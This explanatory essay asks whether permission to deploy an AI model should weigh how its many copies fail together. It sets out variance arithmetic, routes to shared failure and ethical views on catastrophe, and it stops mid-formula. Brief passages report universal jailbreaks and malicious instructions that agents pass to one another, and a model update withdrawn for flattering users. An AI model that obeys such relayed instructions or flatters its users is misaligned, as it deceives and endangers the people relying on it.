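# Should permission to deploy an AI model depend on how its copies fail together?

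## How identical copies turn one fault into many failures

A trained AI model consists of a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone who holds the weights can run many copies of the model, or instances, on many machines, all with the same weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale risks from AI, contrasts this with training human experts, who must each be educated separately, whereas another copy needs only computing power, memory, energy and upkeep. The copies may also share the model's weaknesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people already rely on a small number of models, and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it.

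The decision whether to deploy a model can rest on the mean harm rate alone, which is the expected harm per use or per year, or it can also take account of how the harm clusters. These two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about the same model, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a developer has two models and runs a million copies of each. Each model averages one harmful failure a day across all its copies. In the independent model, every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, whatever the other copies do. In the all-or-none model, nothing goes wrong on 999,999 days out of a million, and on the remaining day every copy fails.

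A million copies is a round but plausible number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of published predictions about AI development, predicted that a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of a very advanced model by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing resources.

With the independent model, about 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have one, and 18% have two. A day with ten or more failures comes about once in 25,000 years. The chance of a year without harm is roughly e⁻³⁶⁵, which is effectively zero, and the year's total will be near 365 failures. The all-or-none model has a chance of about 365 in a million, or 0.04%, of doing any harm in a year. If it does, it harms a million people in a day, assuming each failure harms one person.

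The two models' safety records would therefore mislead anyone worried about disasters. After a year, the independent model would have about 365 recorded harms, while the all-or-none model would almost certainly have none.

### The variance of the total

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this difference. Let n be the number of copies and p the chance that any one copy fails on a given day. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i fails that day and 0 if it does not, so the number of copies that fail that day is S = X₁ + … + Xₙ. Each Xᵢ has mean p and variance p(1−p), and S has mean np.

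The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, and n copies make n(n−1) ordered pairs. The failure correlation, ρ, is the covariance of two scores divided by p(1−p). It is 0 when one copy's failure has no bearing on another's, and 1 when the copies fail all together or not at all. Each pair therefore adds ρp(1−p), and the total comes to:

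Var(S) = np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

When n is one million and p is one in a million, np(1−p) is almost exactly 1. The variance is then about 1 in the independent model (ρ = 0) and about 1,000,000 in the all-or-none model (ρ = 1).

The term (n−1)ρ makes even tiny correlations matter when there are many copies. With a million copies, a ρ of one in a million doubles the variance, and nobody could detect a correlation that small by running two copies side by side.

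A larger fleet does not help either, unless the failures are independent. With 100 million copies, the independent model has a mean of 100 failures a day and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10, so its daily count varies less relative to the mean than it would in a smaller fleet. In the all-or-none model, the standard deviation stays at 1,000 times the mean however many copies run. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a mathematical monograph on groups of AI agents that share one model, proves a general version of this. It splits each agent's harm into a shared shock of size M, which strikes with probability p_s, and a separate random part with mean μ. It then calculates the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst fraction w of cases. If w is at least p_s, the expected shortfall per agent approaches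 Mp_s/w + μ as the fleet grows, while the mean is only Mp_s + μ. The gap between them never closes, whereas without a shared shock it shrinks to zero.

With w set at one day in a thousand, the independent model averages about six failures on its worst days, while the all-or-none model averages 1,000. The theorem assumes the shared shock, and the monograph's own numerical examples are illustrations that are not fitted to any real deployment.

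Average results can improve even as the worst cases get worse. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student prize essay at Cambridge, applies the same variance formula to employees who all rely on one AI system, and simulates an organisation of 200 of them. Average errors fall by 38%, but worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56%. The figures depend on Hatmi's assumptions, including a crisis in 8% of quarters, and the essay presents them as a stress test, not a forecast. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated financial markets, similarly warns that a model can score best on every standard evaluation and still add a large shared risk to each system it joins, which no current audit would find. The study describes whether this holds outside finance as an open question.

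### Not knowing the failure rate

Correlation does not require a dramatic event that strikes every copy on the same day. Ignorance of the failure rate is enough.

Suppose the evaluators of a new model are 99% sure that it has no harmful flaw, but see a 1% chance of a flaw that would make each copy fail on one day in 10,000, independently of the others. The average chance of failure is again one in a million per copy per day, or an average of one failure a day across the fleet. But one copy's failure is now evidence that the flaw exists, so it raises the chance that any other given copy fails that day from one in a million to one in 10,000.

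Credit analysts have a standard way of handling this, since borrowers too may share a default rate that nobody knows exactly. Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2022), in *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*, use it for credit card holders. Call the uncertain rate Q. For any fixed value of Q the failures are independent, so the chance that two given copies both fail is the average of Q². Their covariance is that average minus p², which is simply the variance of Q, and so:

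ρ = Var(Q) / [p(1−p)]

In the example, the average of Q² is 0.01 × (1/10,000)², or 10⁻¹⁰, and Var(Q) is slightly less. Dividing Var(Q) by one in a million gives a ρ of about 0.0001. With that ρ, the variance formula gives a variance of about 100.

Nuclear engineers met a different form of this problem, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists in its glossary of risk terms as the "state-of-knowledge correlation". Identical components share one body of failure data, so an error in that data affects the estimates for all of them. Analysts who ignore this correlation understate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it. They understate the average whenever an accident requires two failures. Suppose one copy does a task, a second copy checks it, and harm results only if both fail. Treating the copies as independent gives a chance of p², or one in a trillion. The true chance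 is the average of Q², or one in ten billion, a hundred times higher.

| Model (a million copies) | Mean failures a day | ρ | Variance | Chance of any harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0 | about 1 | near certainty |
| Unknown rate | 1 | about 0.0001 | about 100 | about 1% |
| All-or-none | 1 | 1 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.04% |

The unknown-rate model differs from the all-or-none model in how much observation can reveal, which matters for any release rule. In the unknown-rate model, the flaw is either present every day or absent every day. Over a year, there is a 99% probability of no harm and a 1% probability of about 36,500 harms. One day at full scale would show whether the flaw is present, because a flawed fleet would produce around a hundred failures that day. Under the all-or-none model, even a year without failures would reveal almost nothing. The NRC glossary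 similarly distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to randomness, which more data cannot reduce.

ρ also doesn't show how bad the rarest days can be. Doria and colleagues treat the exact shape of Q's distribution as a minor matter because, once p and ρ are fixed, it seems to affect losses only beyond the 99th percentile. That may be acceptable for a card issuer, but a rule about disasters has to cover days far rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose a model's copies fail independently, with a little under one failure a day in total, except that 10,000 of them fail together on one day in a million. Its mean, ρ and variance nearly match those of the unknown-rate model, yet the unknown-rate model almost never produces more than 150 failures in a day.

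### How copies come to fail together

The simplest way for one fault to cause many failures is through a shared input. Copies with the same weights tend to mishandle the same question, so a document, form or news item that makes one copy fail can do the same to every copy that reads it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that similar agents can react the same way to shared information. Even models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

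A date or an event in the world can also trigger the same fault in many copies at once, without any shared document. A fault in how a model handles leap days, for example, would have no effect in any copy until a leap day came. Market shocks can have a similar effect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that in the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms with similar rules moved together and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

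Developers also cause shared failures when they send out a faulty update. An update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, according to Hatmi. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter its users.

An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards can use it on all the others with almost no extra effort. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, includes among its examples universal jailbreaks (prompts that work against many models) and malicious instructions that agents pass on to one another. It cautions that security researchers found most of the known weaknesses, and that few have been used at scale.

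The last route is a service that all copies depend on, such as human reviewers, a remote help desk or a monitoring system. The service may handle scattered requests easily but collapse when every copy requests help at once, as Waymo's driverless cars did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Nuclear engineers call such a service a support system. The NRC's example is cooling water in a pressurised-water reactor, where the loss of one system stops the coolant pumps and also disables the emergency equipment meant to deal with the consequences. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* includes the same effect in its model of AI agents, whose capacity for harm rises in bad conditions just as human review becomes saturated.

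Insurers classify these routes by where the failure starts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes a single point of failure from an outside trigger that affects many separate users at once, such as a court ruling that widens liability or the sudden withdrawal of a popular model. Its third category is harm that arises from agents' interactions with each other. Copies of one model are the clearest case of a single point of failure. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes between failures that follow from wide reliance on one model and failures that several different models share.

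### Deployment thresholds and who sets them

A deployment threshold is the level of risk above which nobody may release a model. A legislature can write one into law, a regulator can set one under its existing powers, and a developer can adopt one for itself. Every threshold needs a quantity to measure and a number that sets the limit, and the dispute over shared failure is about which quantity to measure.

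In the United States, it is unsettled who has authority over AI models. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal agencies must develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, explains that developers of these models may give the government up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners. The score triggers a review but does not by itself forbid anything. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some of those involved had pushed unsuccessfully for a compulsory scheme.

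The administration has gone further in practice than the text does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name, and points to the export controls that forced two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public use in June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders. They therefore cannot tell whether it accounts for copies failing together.

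California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state applies the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

Whether a safety limit can account for copies failing together depends on the quantity it limits. One of the NRC's safety goals is that, for people who live within a mile of a nuclear plant, the average individual risk of prompt death from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from everything else. A limit on average individual risk cannot distinguish the independent model from the all-or-none model, because the average user faces the same risk from each. For irreversible harm, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proposes limiting the probability that such an event happens anywhere in the fleet to below a fixed tolerance.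 If the event is 10,000 people harmed in one day and the tolerance is one in 10,000 a year, the independent model passes by an enormous margin, but the all-or-none model fails because it puts the probability of such an event at about one in 2,700 a year.

### Attitudes to catastrophe

Whether the all-or-none model ought to fail is a question about values, and economists have precise terms for it. A mean-preserving spread makes outcomes more extreme without changing their average. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use this idea to define when one risk is more catastrophic than another. A distribution of deaths d is more catastrophic than d′ if, for every concave function f (one whose graph is straight or bends downwards), the expected value of f(d) is no higher than that of f(d′). The two averages must be equal for this to hold, because a straight line counts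 as concave whether it slopes up or down.

In their smallest example, the US President and Vice President must both fly to a ceremony, and any flight crashes with probability p. If they share a plane, both die with probability p. If they fly separately, exactly one dies with probability 2p(1−p) and both die with probability p². Expected deaths are 2p in either case, and sharing is a mean-preserving spread of flying separately. Sharing also makes it more likely that nobody dies. The same comparison applies to the three models in the table above, with a million copies instead of two travellers. Each model is a mean-preserving spread of the one above it.

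Given two risks with equal expected deaths, a catastrophe-averse person prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out, a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the other, and a catastrophe-neutral person is indifferent. Rheinberger and Treich quote a case for acceptance from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes has an unknown defect. If each takes a different plane, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each still has a three-in-four chance of surviving, and there is little chance that any of them will be left to grieve for the others. For aversion, they cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with a 50% chance of 400 deaths and a certainty of 200. The expected toll is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would have a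 government address the risk of 200 million deaths first, because losing most of a nation harms society far more than a million separate losses of 200.

Variance alone does not capture these attitudes. A mean-preserving spread always has a larger variance than the original risk, but one risk can have a larger variance than another without being a mean-preserving spread of it, and this definition leaves some pairs of risks unranked. Catastrophe aversion also differs from wanting to minimize the worst case, because a catastrophe-averse person also cares about the second-worst case, the third-worst, and so on.

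There are four competing views on what a deployment threshold should count. In expected-value approaches to ethics and decision theory, only the mean harm rate matters, so a model whose copies fail independently should get the same verdict as one whose copies all fail together, if their mean rates are equal. A second view follows the regulation of hazardous industry, where some limits grow stricter as the possible death toll of a single accident rises. Under this view, a release test would count the spread of harm as well as its average. An insurer's approach would allow a release only if someone can pay for the losses in a year when many copies fail at once. Safety engineers would limit how many people a single fault can reach before something stops it.

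## The case for judging a model by its average harm

If every life counts equally, a death matters as much when it happens alone as when it is one of many. Someone killed by the independent model on an ordinary day loses as much as someone killed on the one day the all-or-none model fails. On this view, a regulator should compare the total deaths expected from each model. Following any other rule will sometimes lead to more expected deaths. For example, a regulator who rejected an all-or-none model with 365 expected deaths a year in favor of an independent model with 400 would be accepting 35 more.

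Researchers made this argument about nuclear plants and chemical leaks long before it came up for AI. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, cites decision researchers who held that officials are morally obliged to save as many lives as they can, whether people would die one at a time or together. Heart disease and smoking kill far more people in rich countries than disasters do, so money spent preventing rare disasters might save more lives if it went to other risks.

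Linnerooth-Buyer compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people, which closely match the three models in the table above. In the first, each person has a separate one-in-1,000 chance of dying. In the second, a chemical has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, and if it is, each person has a one-in-100 chance of dying. The third has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. Each risk has an expected toll of one death and gives each person a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. People who care only about their own survival would therefore pay the same to remove any of the three.

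Standard cost-benefit analysis leads to the same conclusion because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per death when Rheinberger and Treich wrote their review. At that value, if every failure killed one person, the independent and all-or-none models would each cost about $2.9 billion a year.

Linnerooth-Buyer objects that this neutrality comes from an assumption about people and that cost-benefit analysis does not require it. Some people may dislike having one coin decide the fate of a whole group, because nobody in the group has any control over it. They can dislike this without thinking a life is worth more when others end at the same time. If an analyst asked what they would pay, they might give a higher figure for the third risk than for the first.

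Objecting to bunched deaths can conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980. Suppose two of the 1,000 people each have a 50% chance of dying and the other 998 face no risk. The expected toll is again one, and no more than two people can die. If all 1,000 share the risk equally and independently, there is a small chance that five or ten people die, and in principle all 1,000 could. Someone who wants the death toll to vary as little as possible must therefore prefer putting the whole risk on two people to spreading it equally.

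Keeney's conflict matters less for AI models than it appears. The independent and all-or-none models expose every user to the same risk, so a regulator can prefer the independent one without treating anyone unfairly. As Rheinberger and Treich point out, Keeney's result also assumes that individual risks are independent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the average-harm view its most rigorous support in 1955, with a theorem that rests on three assumptions. The first is that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that society's ranking has the same form. The third is that if every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that society's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

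W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Treating people equally means giving them all the same weight. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not its parts are correlated, so:

E[W] = a₁E[U₁] + a₂E[U₂] + … + aₙE[Uₙ]

Each term depends on only one person's prospects. Correlation is a relation between people, so it affects the variance, whose formula has a term for every pair, but not the average. The third assumption leads to the same result more directly. If each user has the same chance of harm under the independent model as under the all-or-none model, and users care only about what happens to themselves, then every user is indifferent between the models, and society must be too.

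Rheinberger and Treich illustrate this with two people and a coin. In one arrangement, both live if the coin lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In the other, exactly one of them dies, and the coin determines which. Each person has an even chance in both arrangements, so the sum of expected utilities is the same. Giving extra weight to people with poor prospects still leaves the arrangements equal, as long as the weighting applies to their chances before the toss. Rheinberger and Treich add that the leading economic models of climate change use a utilitarian sum, so their results don't depend on whether deaths happen together.

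A regulator who rejects this conclusion and prefers one of the coin arrangements to the other must let the value of saving one person depend on what happens to everyone else. The case for fixing a fault that threatens ten people might then depend on how many others had died in an unrelated flood. The regulator may also have to overrule everyone affected. Suppose the two models in the example of 365 and 400 expected deaths would serve the same million people. Each person would be less likely to die with the all-or-none model, so all of them would choose it if survival were all they cared about.

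Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. In a third version of the coin example, which Rheinberger and Treich take from the economist Peter Diamond, one person is certain to live and the other is certain to die. The sum of expected utilities is still the same, so Harsanyi's formula rates this as no worse than letting a fair coin choose the victim. Many people think the coin is fairer. If they are right, the formula leaves out something important about how a society distributes risk, and it could leave out something about correlation too.

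### When people would rather share a fate

Harsanyi's theorem rules out caring about correlation for its own sake, but correlation can still matter through its effects, because people's utilities can depend on what happens to others. These effects can make correlation desirable. In Schelling's example, a family of four chooses among four aircraft, one of which is defective. The expected number of deaths is one whether they travel together or separately, but travelling together cuts the expected number of bereaved family members from three to zero. Schelling concluded that society should encourage the family to take the same plane.

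Some economists have extended this reasoning to disasters in general. Linnerooth-Buyer notes Richard Zeckhauser's argument that people might pay less to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent the same number of scattered deaths, because fewer people are left to suffer when whole families and communities die together.

The argument depends on who shares the risk. The family members in Schelling's example are the people who would grieve most for one another. A million users of an AI model are mostly strangers, and if they all died on one day, they would leave roughly as many grieving relatives as if they had died on different days. Hospitals, courts and emergency services would also have to deal with all the cases at once. Sunstein's argument about the loss of 200 million people has the same form as Schelling's but supports the opposite conclusion, because it relies on the further damage to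 society when so many die together.

Someone who accepts Harsanyi's theorem can agree with both Schelling and Sunstein by including grief and social breakdown in the average harm. But a release test that measured only average deaths per use would then miss the additional damage done by a million deaths in a day. An evaluator would have to estimate how total harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures, which would require knowing how likely the failures are to coincide.

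### A designer who settles many choices at once

Another argument for using averages starts from the position of an AI system's designer. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf a self-driving car or a robot nurse makes its decisions. It could act for its user, or for a designer or regulator whose choices govern thousands of such machines. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem, and argues that the answer determines how the machine should treat risk.

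Thoma first considers a single choice, in which a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is higher at the second accident (1.5 rather than 1), but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. This is even clearer if the chance of saving three people drops to 34%. The expected number saved at the second accident is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre would still have to send the team there, even though it would probably save nobody.

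In the other example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma again thinks a reasonable driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

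These choices look different to a designer, who must settle many of them with one policy. Suppose the policy covers 100 rescues with independent outcomes. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (the exact figure is about 0.04%). For 100,000 independent lane decisions, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, with about a 0.1% chance of fewer than 250 deaths. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250. The riskier policy is almost certain to turn out better in both examples, and Thoma concludes that a designer would be unreasonable to choose the cautious one. The designer should therefore make the machine risk-neutral in each choice.

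Thoma does not claim that the designer's perspective must always prevail. Letting it prevail would allow companies or governments to impose an attitude to risk on users who might reasonably disagree with it, in decisions that people used to make for themselves. In a shorter essay on the same argument, Thoma says the right answer may vary with the context.

The economist Paul Samuelson discussed this pattern of choices in 1963. A colleague had refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but offered to take 100 such bets in a row. Samuelson called this a fallacy of large numbers. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much money the earlier bets had won or lost. Then the colleague should refuse the 100th bet after taking 99. That makes the 99th bet the last one, so the colleague should refuse it too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier bet, back to the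 first. Adding more bets makes the average result per bet more predictable, but it also widens the range of possible totals.

Thoma accepts that expected utility theory has trouble with anyone who refuses one bet but takes 100. But the rescue and driving examples involve two decision makers. The driver faces one choice and the designer faces thousands, so neither is inconsistent. This defends the designer against Samuelson's charge, but when the outcomes are correlated, the designer still can't be nearly certain of a better total.

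### The same choices without independence

Thoma specifies that the 100 rescues are independent. Suppose instead that they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because every copy of the rescue system relies on the same map. Always choosing the second accident then saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. The average is still 150, but the chance of doing worse than the cautious policy rises from 0.04% to 50%.

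| How the 100 rescues are linked | Average saved by the risky policy | Chance it saves fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 150 | about 0.04% |
| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.1) | 150 | about one in six |
| One coin for all (ρ = 1) | 150 | 50% |

In the middle row, all the rescues share an uncertain chance of success, which follows a beta distribution (a standard bell-like curve between 0 and 1) centred on one half. Even this fairly weak correlation removes the near-certainty that Thoma's argument relies on, and more rescues would not restore it. With a million rescues, the risky policy would still have roughly a one-in-six chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one.

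When the correlation is complete, the designer faces a larger version of the single rescue, choosing between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300. Thoma argued that a rescue coordinator may reasonably prefer one certain rescue to an even chance of three. If so, it seems reasonable for a designer to prefer saving the 100. Likewise, if one draw settles all 100,000 cases in the lane example, staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing 100,000 people and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing 200,000.

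A defender of averages can reply that the expected total has not changed. The risky rescue policy still saves 150 people on average, and changing lanes still kills 200 instead of 300. If each life counts equally and Harsanyi's assumptions hold, that settles the matter, and the designer never needed to be nearly certain of a better result. The reply is sound, but it relies entirely on Harsanyi's argument. Thoma's argument gave people who think some caution is reasonable a reason to be risk neutral, but that reason no longer holds when the copies fail together.

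Copies of one model may share their faults, but different models might not, so a regulator who rules on enough models could expect the good and bad luck to even out. But the all-or-none model has about a 0.04% chance of a disaster each year, so a regulator would have to oversee around 2,700 such models for a year, or one for 2,700 years, to expect a single disaster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, applications in healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of models. With so few models, the recorded harm may never come close to the average, and the models' faults may not be independent either.

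### What people say about bunched deaths

In most surveys, the public does not want large accidents to carry extra weight, although many proposals for regulating hazards are based on the assumption that it does. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them people leaned towards catastrophe acceptance, in three towards catastrophe aversion, and the other three were mixed.

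Rheinberger and Treich describe a survey from *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. But Slovic and colleagues argued that no formula based only on the number killed, including a simple count of deaths, could capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents also provide information about future risks. A failure that kills one person can reveal a danger to many more, as it would if every copy of a model had the same fault.

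Studies of transport safety produced similar results. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, a study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of these, 20% thought the single accident was worse and 67% thought the separate accidents were. Only 23% wanted to spend a fixed safety budget on preventing large accidents. People valued safety more highly on the Underground than on the roads, but Jones-Lee and Loomes traced this to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and found that the possibility of a large accident contributed nothing. In two later surveys, reported in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) found that respondents placed more value on preventing deaths caused by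 a failure of the rail system than deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour. A threshold based on averages could include such a premium by giving some kinds of death more weight, wherever and whenever they occur.

Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance may be evidence about fairness instead. Keller and Sarin (1988) asked 53 people to imagine a disease threatening 100 islanders, with too little serum to protect them all fully. They could give everyone a low dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of dying. Or they could give 50 northerners a double dose and 50 southerners nothing, leaving the northerners with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. Both options had an expected toll of ten deaths, and 52 of the 53 people chose equal doses. Equal doses make the death toll only slightly more variable, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96.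 Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. It seems unlikely that anyone chose equal doses because they wanted deaths to happen together.

The answers can be unstable, as another of Keller and Sarin's questions shows. An earlier study asked whether society should sacrifice one unnamed person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face an independent one-in-100 chance of death, and 100 of 118 people approved of the sacrifice, which keeps the toll at exactly one. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred to let everyone take the chance.

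Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, measured how people weigh large accidents against small ones. Respondents chose between road-safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died in them. Rheinberger assumed that the badness of an accident with d deaths is d raised to a power γ. If γ is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If γ is above 1, people are catastrophe averse, meaning they consider one large accident worse than several small ones with the same total deaths. If it is below 1, they consider the large accident less bad. Rheinberger estimated γ at 0.84, which makes an accident that kills six people about as bad as 4.5 accidents that kill one person each.

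This result does not support judging models by their average harm, because that would require γ to be exactly 1. A regulator who used 0.84 would count a million deaths in a day as about 110,000 separate deaths, and would prefer the all-or-none model to the independent one. The experiment involved between one and six deaths a year, so it gives little reason to trust the formula for a million deaths.

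Two studies that found catastrophe aversion dealt with larger accidents. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French officials what probability would make an accident killing 100 people, or one killing 1,000, as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident killing ten. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would answer one in 100 and one in 1,000. The officials' answers showed strong aversion to the larger accidents. But the sample was tiny, and Rheinberger and Treich caution that officials responsible for local safety may have had other constraints in mind.

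Itaoka and colleagues (2006) asked people what they would pay to reduce the risks of fossil-fuel and nuclear power, including nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths. Respondents paid attention to how many people an accident would kill but not to how likely it was. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe aversion and suggest that people dread nuclear accidents, which they cannot control, more than the familiar dangers of driving. The result could also mean that respondents had trouble using very small probabilities.

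All these surveys are hypothetical, since researchers can't let people's answers decide who lives. They also ask members of the public to act as social planners, usually without considering what each policy would cost. Wording can reverse the results. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. When James Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain outcome.

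The surveys therefore give regulators little basis for claiming that the public wants large accidents to count for more, at least for familiar hazards with modest death tolls. Nor can the surveys show how much weight such accidents should get. Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the results for larger numbers conflict. Sunstein asked about tolls of up to 200 million and found catastrophe acceptance, but argued that people often neglect unlikely disasters. People may also be unable to feel the difference between very large numbers of deaths, in which case their answers reflect limited imagination more than a considered view.

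Respondents' reasons may not apply to AI either. Some of Rheinberger's participants said afterwards that planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but that rare large ones were due to chance. A fault shared by every copy of a model would be easier to trace to the company that trained the model, and people might be less willing to blame the resulting deaths on bad luck.

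## The case for counting how harm is spread

A release test might penalise harm that comes all at once for a factual reason or a moral one. The factual reason is that a million failures in a day may do more than a million times the damage of one failure, because hospital beds, repair crews and substitutes run out. The moral reason is the judgement that deaths in a single catastrophe are worse than the same number of separate deaths, even if the catastrophe has no further effects. Someone who counts every life equally can accept the factual reason and reject the moral one.

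### When help runs out

Suppose each failure seriously injures one person, hospitals can treat 1,000 such patients a day, and 5% of treated patients die, against 50% of untreated ones. The independent model injures about one person a day. Hospitals can treat them all, so about 18 people die each year. When the all-or-none model fails, it injures a million people in a day, nearly all of them go untreated, and about 500,000 die. The chance of such a day in any year is one in 2,700, so the expected number of deaths is about 180 a year. On average, the two models injure equally many people, but the all-or-none model causes ten times as many deaths.

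The effect does not depend on these invented numbers. Let D(s) be the damage when s copies fail together, and let S be the number that fail. If each further failure adds more damage than the one before, then any mean-preserving spread of S, which makes S more variable without changing its average, raises the average damage, E[D(S)].

Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), a guide from an industrial safety consultancy, gives a smaller example. Losing ten pumps in one accident can cost a factory more than losing ten pumps in separate accidents, because of the effect on the process they serve. Primatech includes the extra cost in the damage estimate. Something similar could happen to businesses that rely on an AI model. A single business can switch providers in an afternoon, but if the developer has to withdraw every copy at once, the other providers may not have the capacity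 to serve all its customers.

Some overload of emergency services is a deliberate choice. No country would keep a million hospital beds empty in case an AI model failed. Jongejan's (2008) thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, *How safe is safe enough?*, argues that setting a sensible level of disaster preparedness includes deciding how often the emergency services may fall short.

The factual reason doesn't cover every shared failure, though. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, points out that harm can be bunched by cause or by the group of people it affects, as well as in time and place. If a fault in a medical model shortened many patients' lives over 20 years, the deaths would have one cause but wouldn't overwhelm any hospital. Similarly, if the unknown-rate model's flaw is present, it injures about 100 people a day, which hospitals in the example could handle, so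 the model causes no more deaths on average than the independent model. Damage can also level off, as when a payment network is already down and further failures in it add little damage. In that case, bunching the failures together reduces the average damage.

### Sunstein's three hazards

Damage is most likely to grow faster than the number of failures when a society can't recover from it. Sunstein describes three hazards, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths, and would first tackle the one that could kill 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he wants cost-benefit analysis to give such catastrophic losses extra weight.

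Sunstein's argument rests mostly on a factual claim. A country that lost two-thirds of its people could also lose its power grid, hospitals and government, and many of the survivors might then die. If so, the expected toll is higher than 200. To isolate the value judgement, suppose instead that a million people die on the same day, one in each of a million towns, and that every town copes. Anyone who still thinks this is worse than a million deaths on different days believes that deaths are worse when they happen together, even if they cause no further harm.

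One way to express that belief is to raise each death toll d to a power γ greater than 1, using the same formula that Rheinberger fitted to survey answers. Another comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. Take a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, where y has probability p. Its value is:

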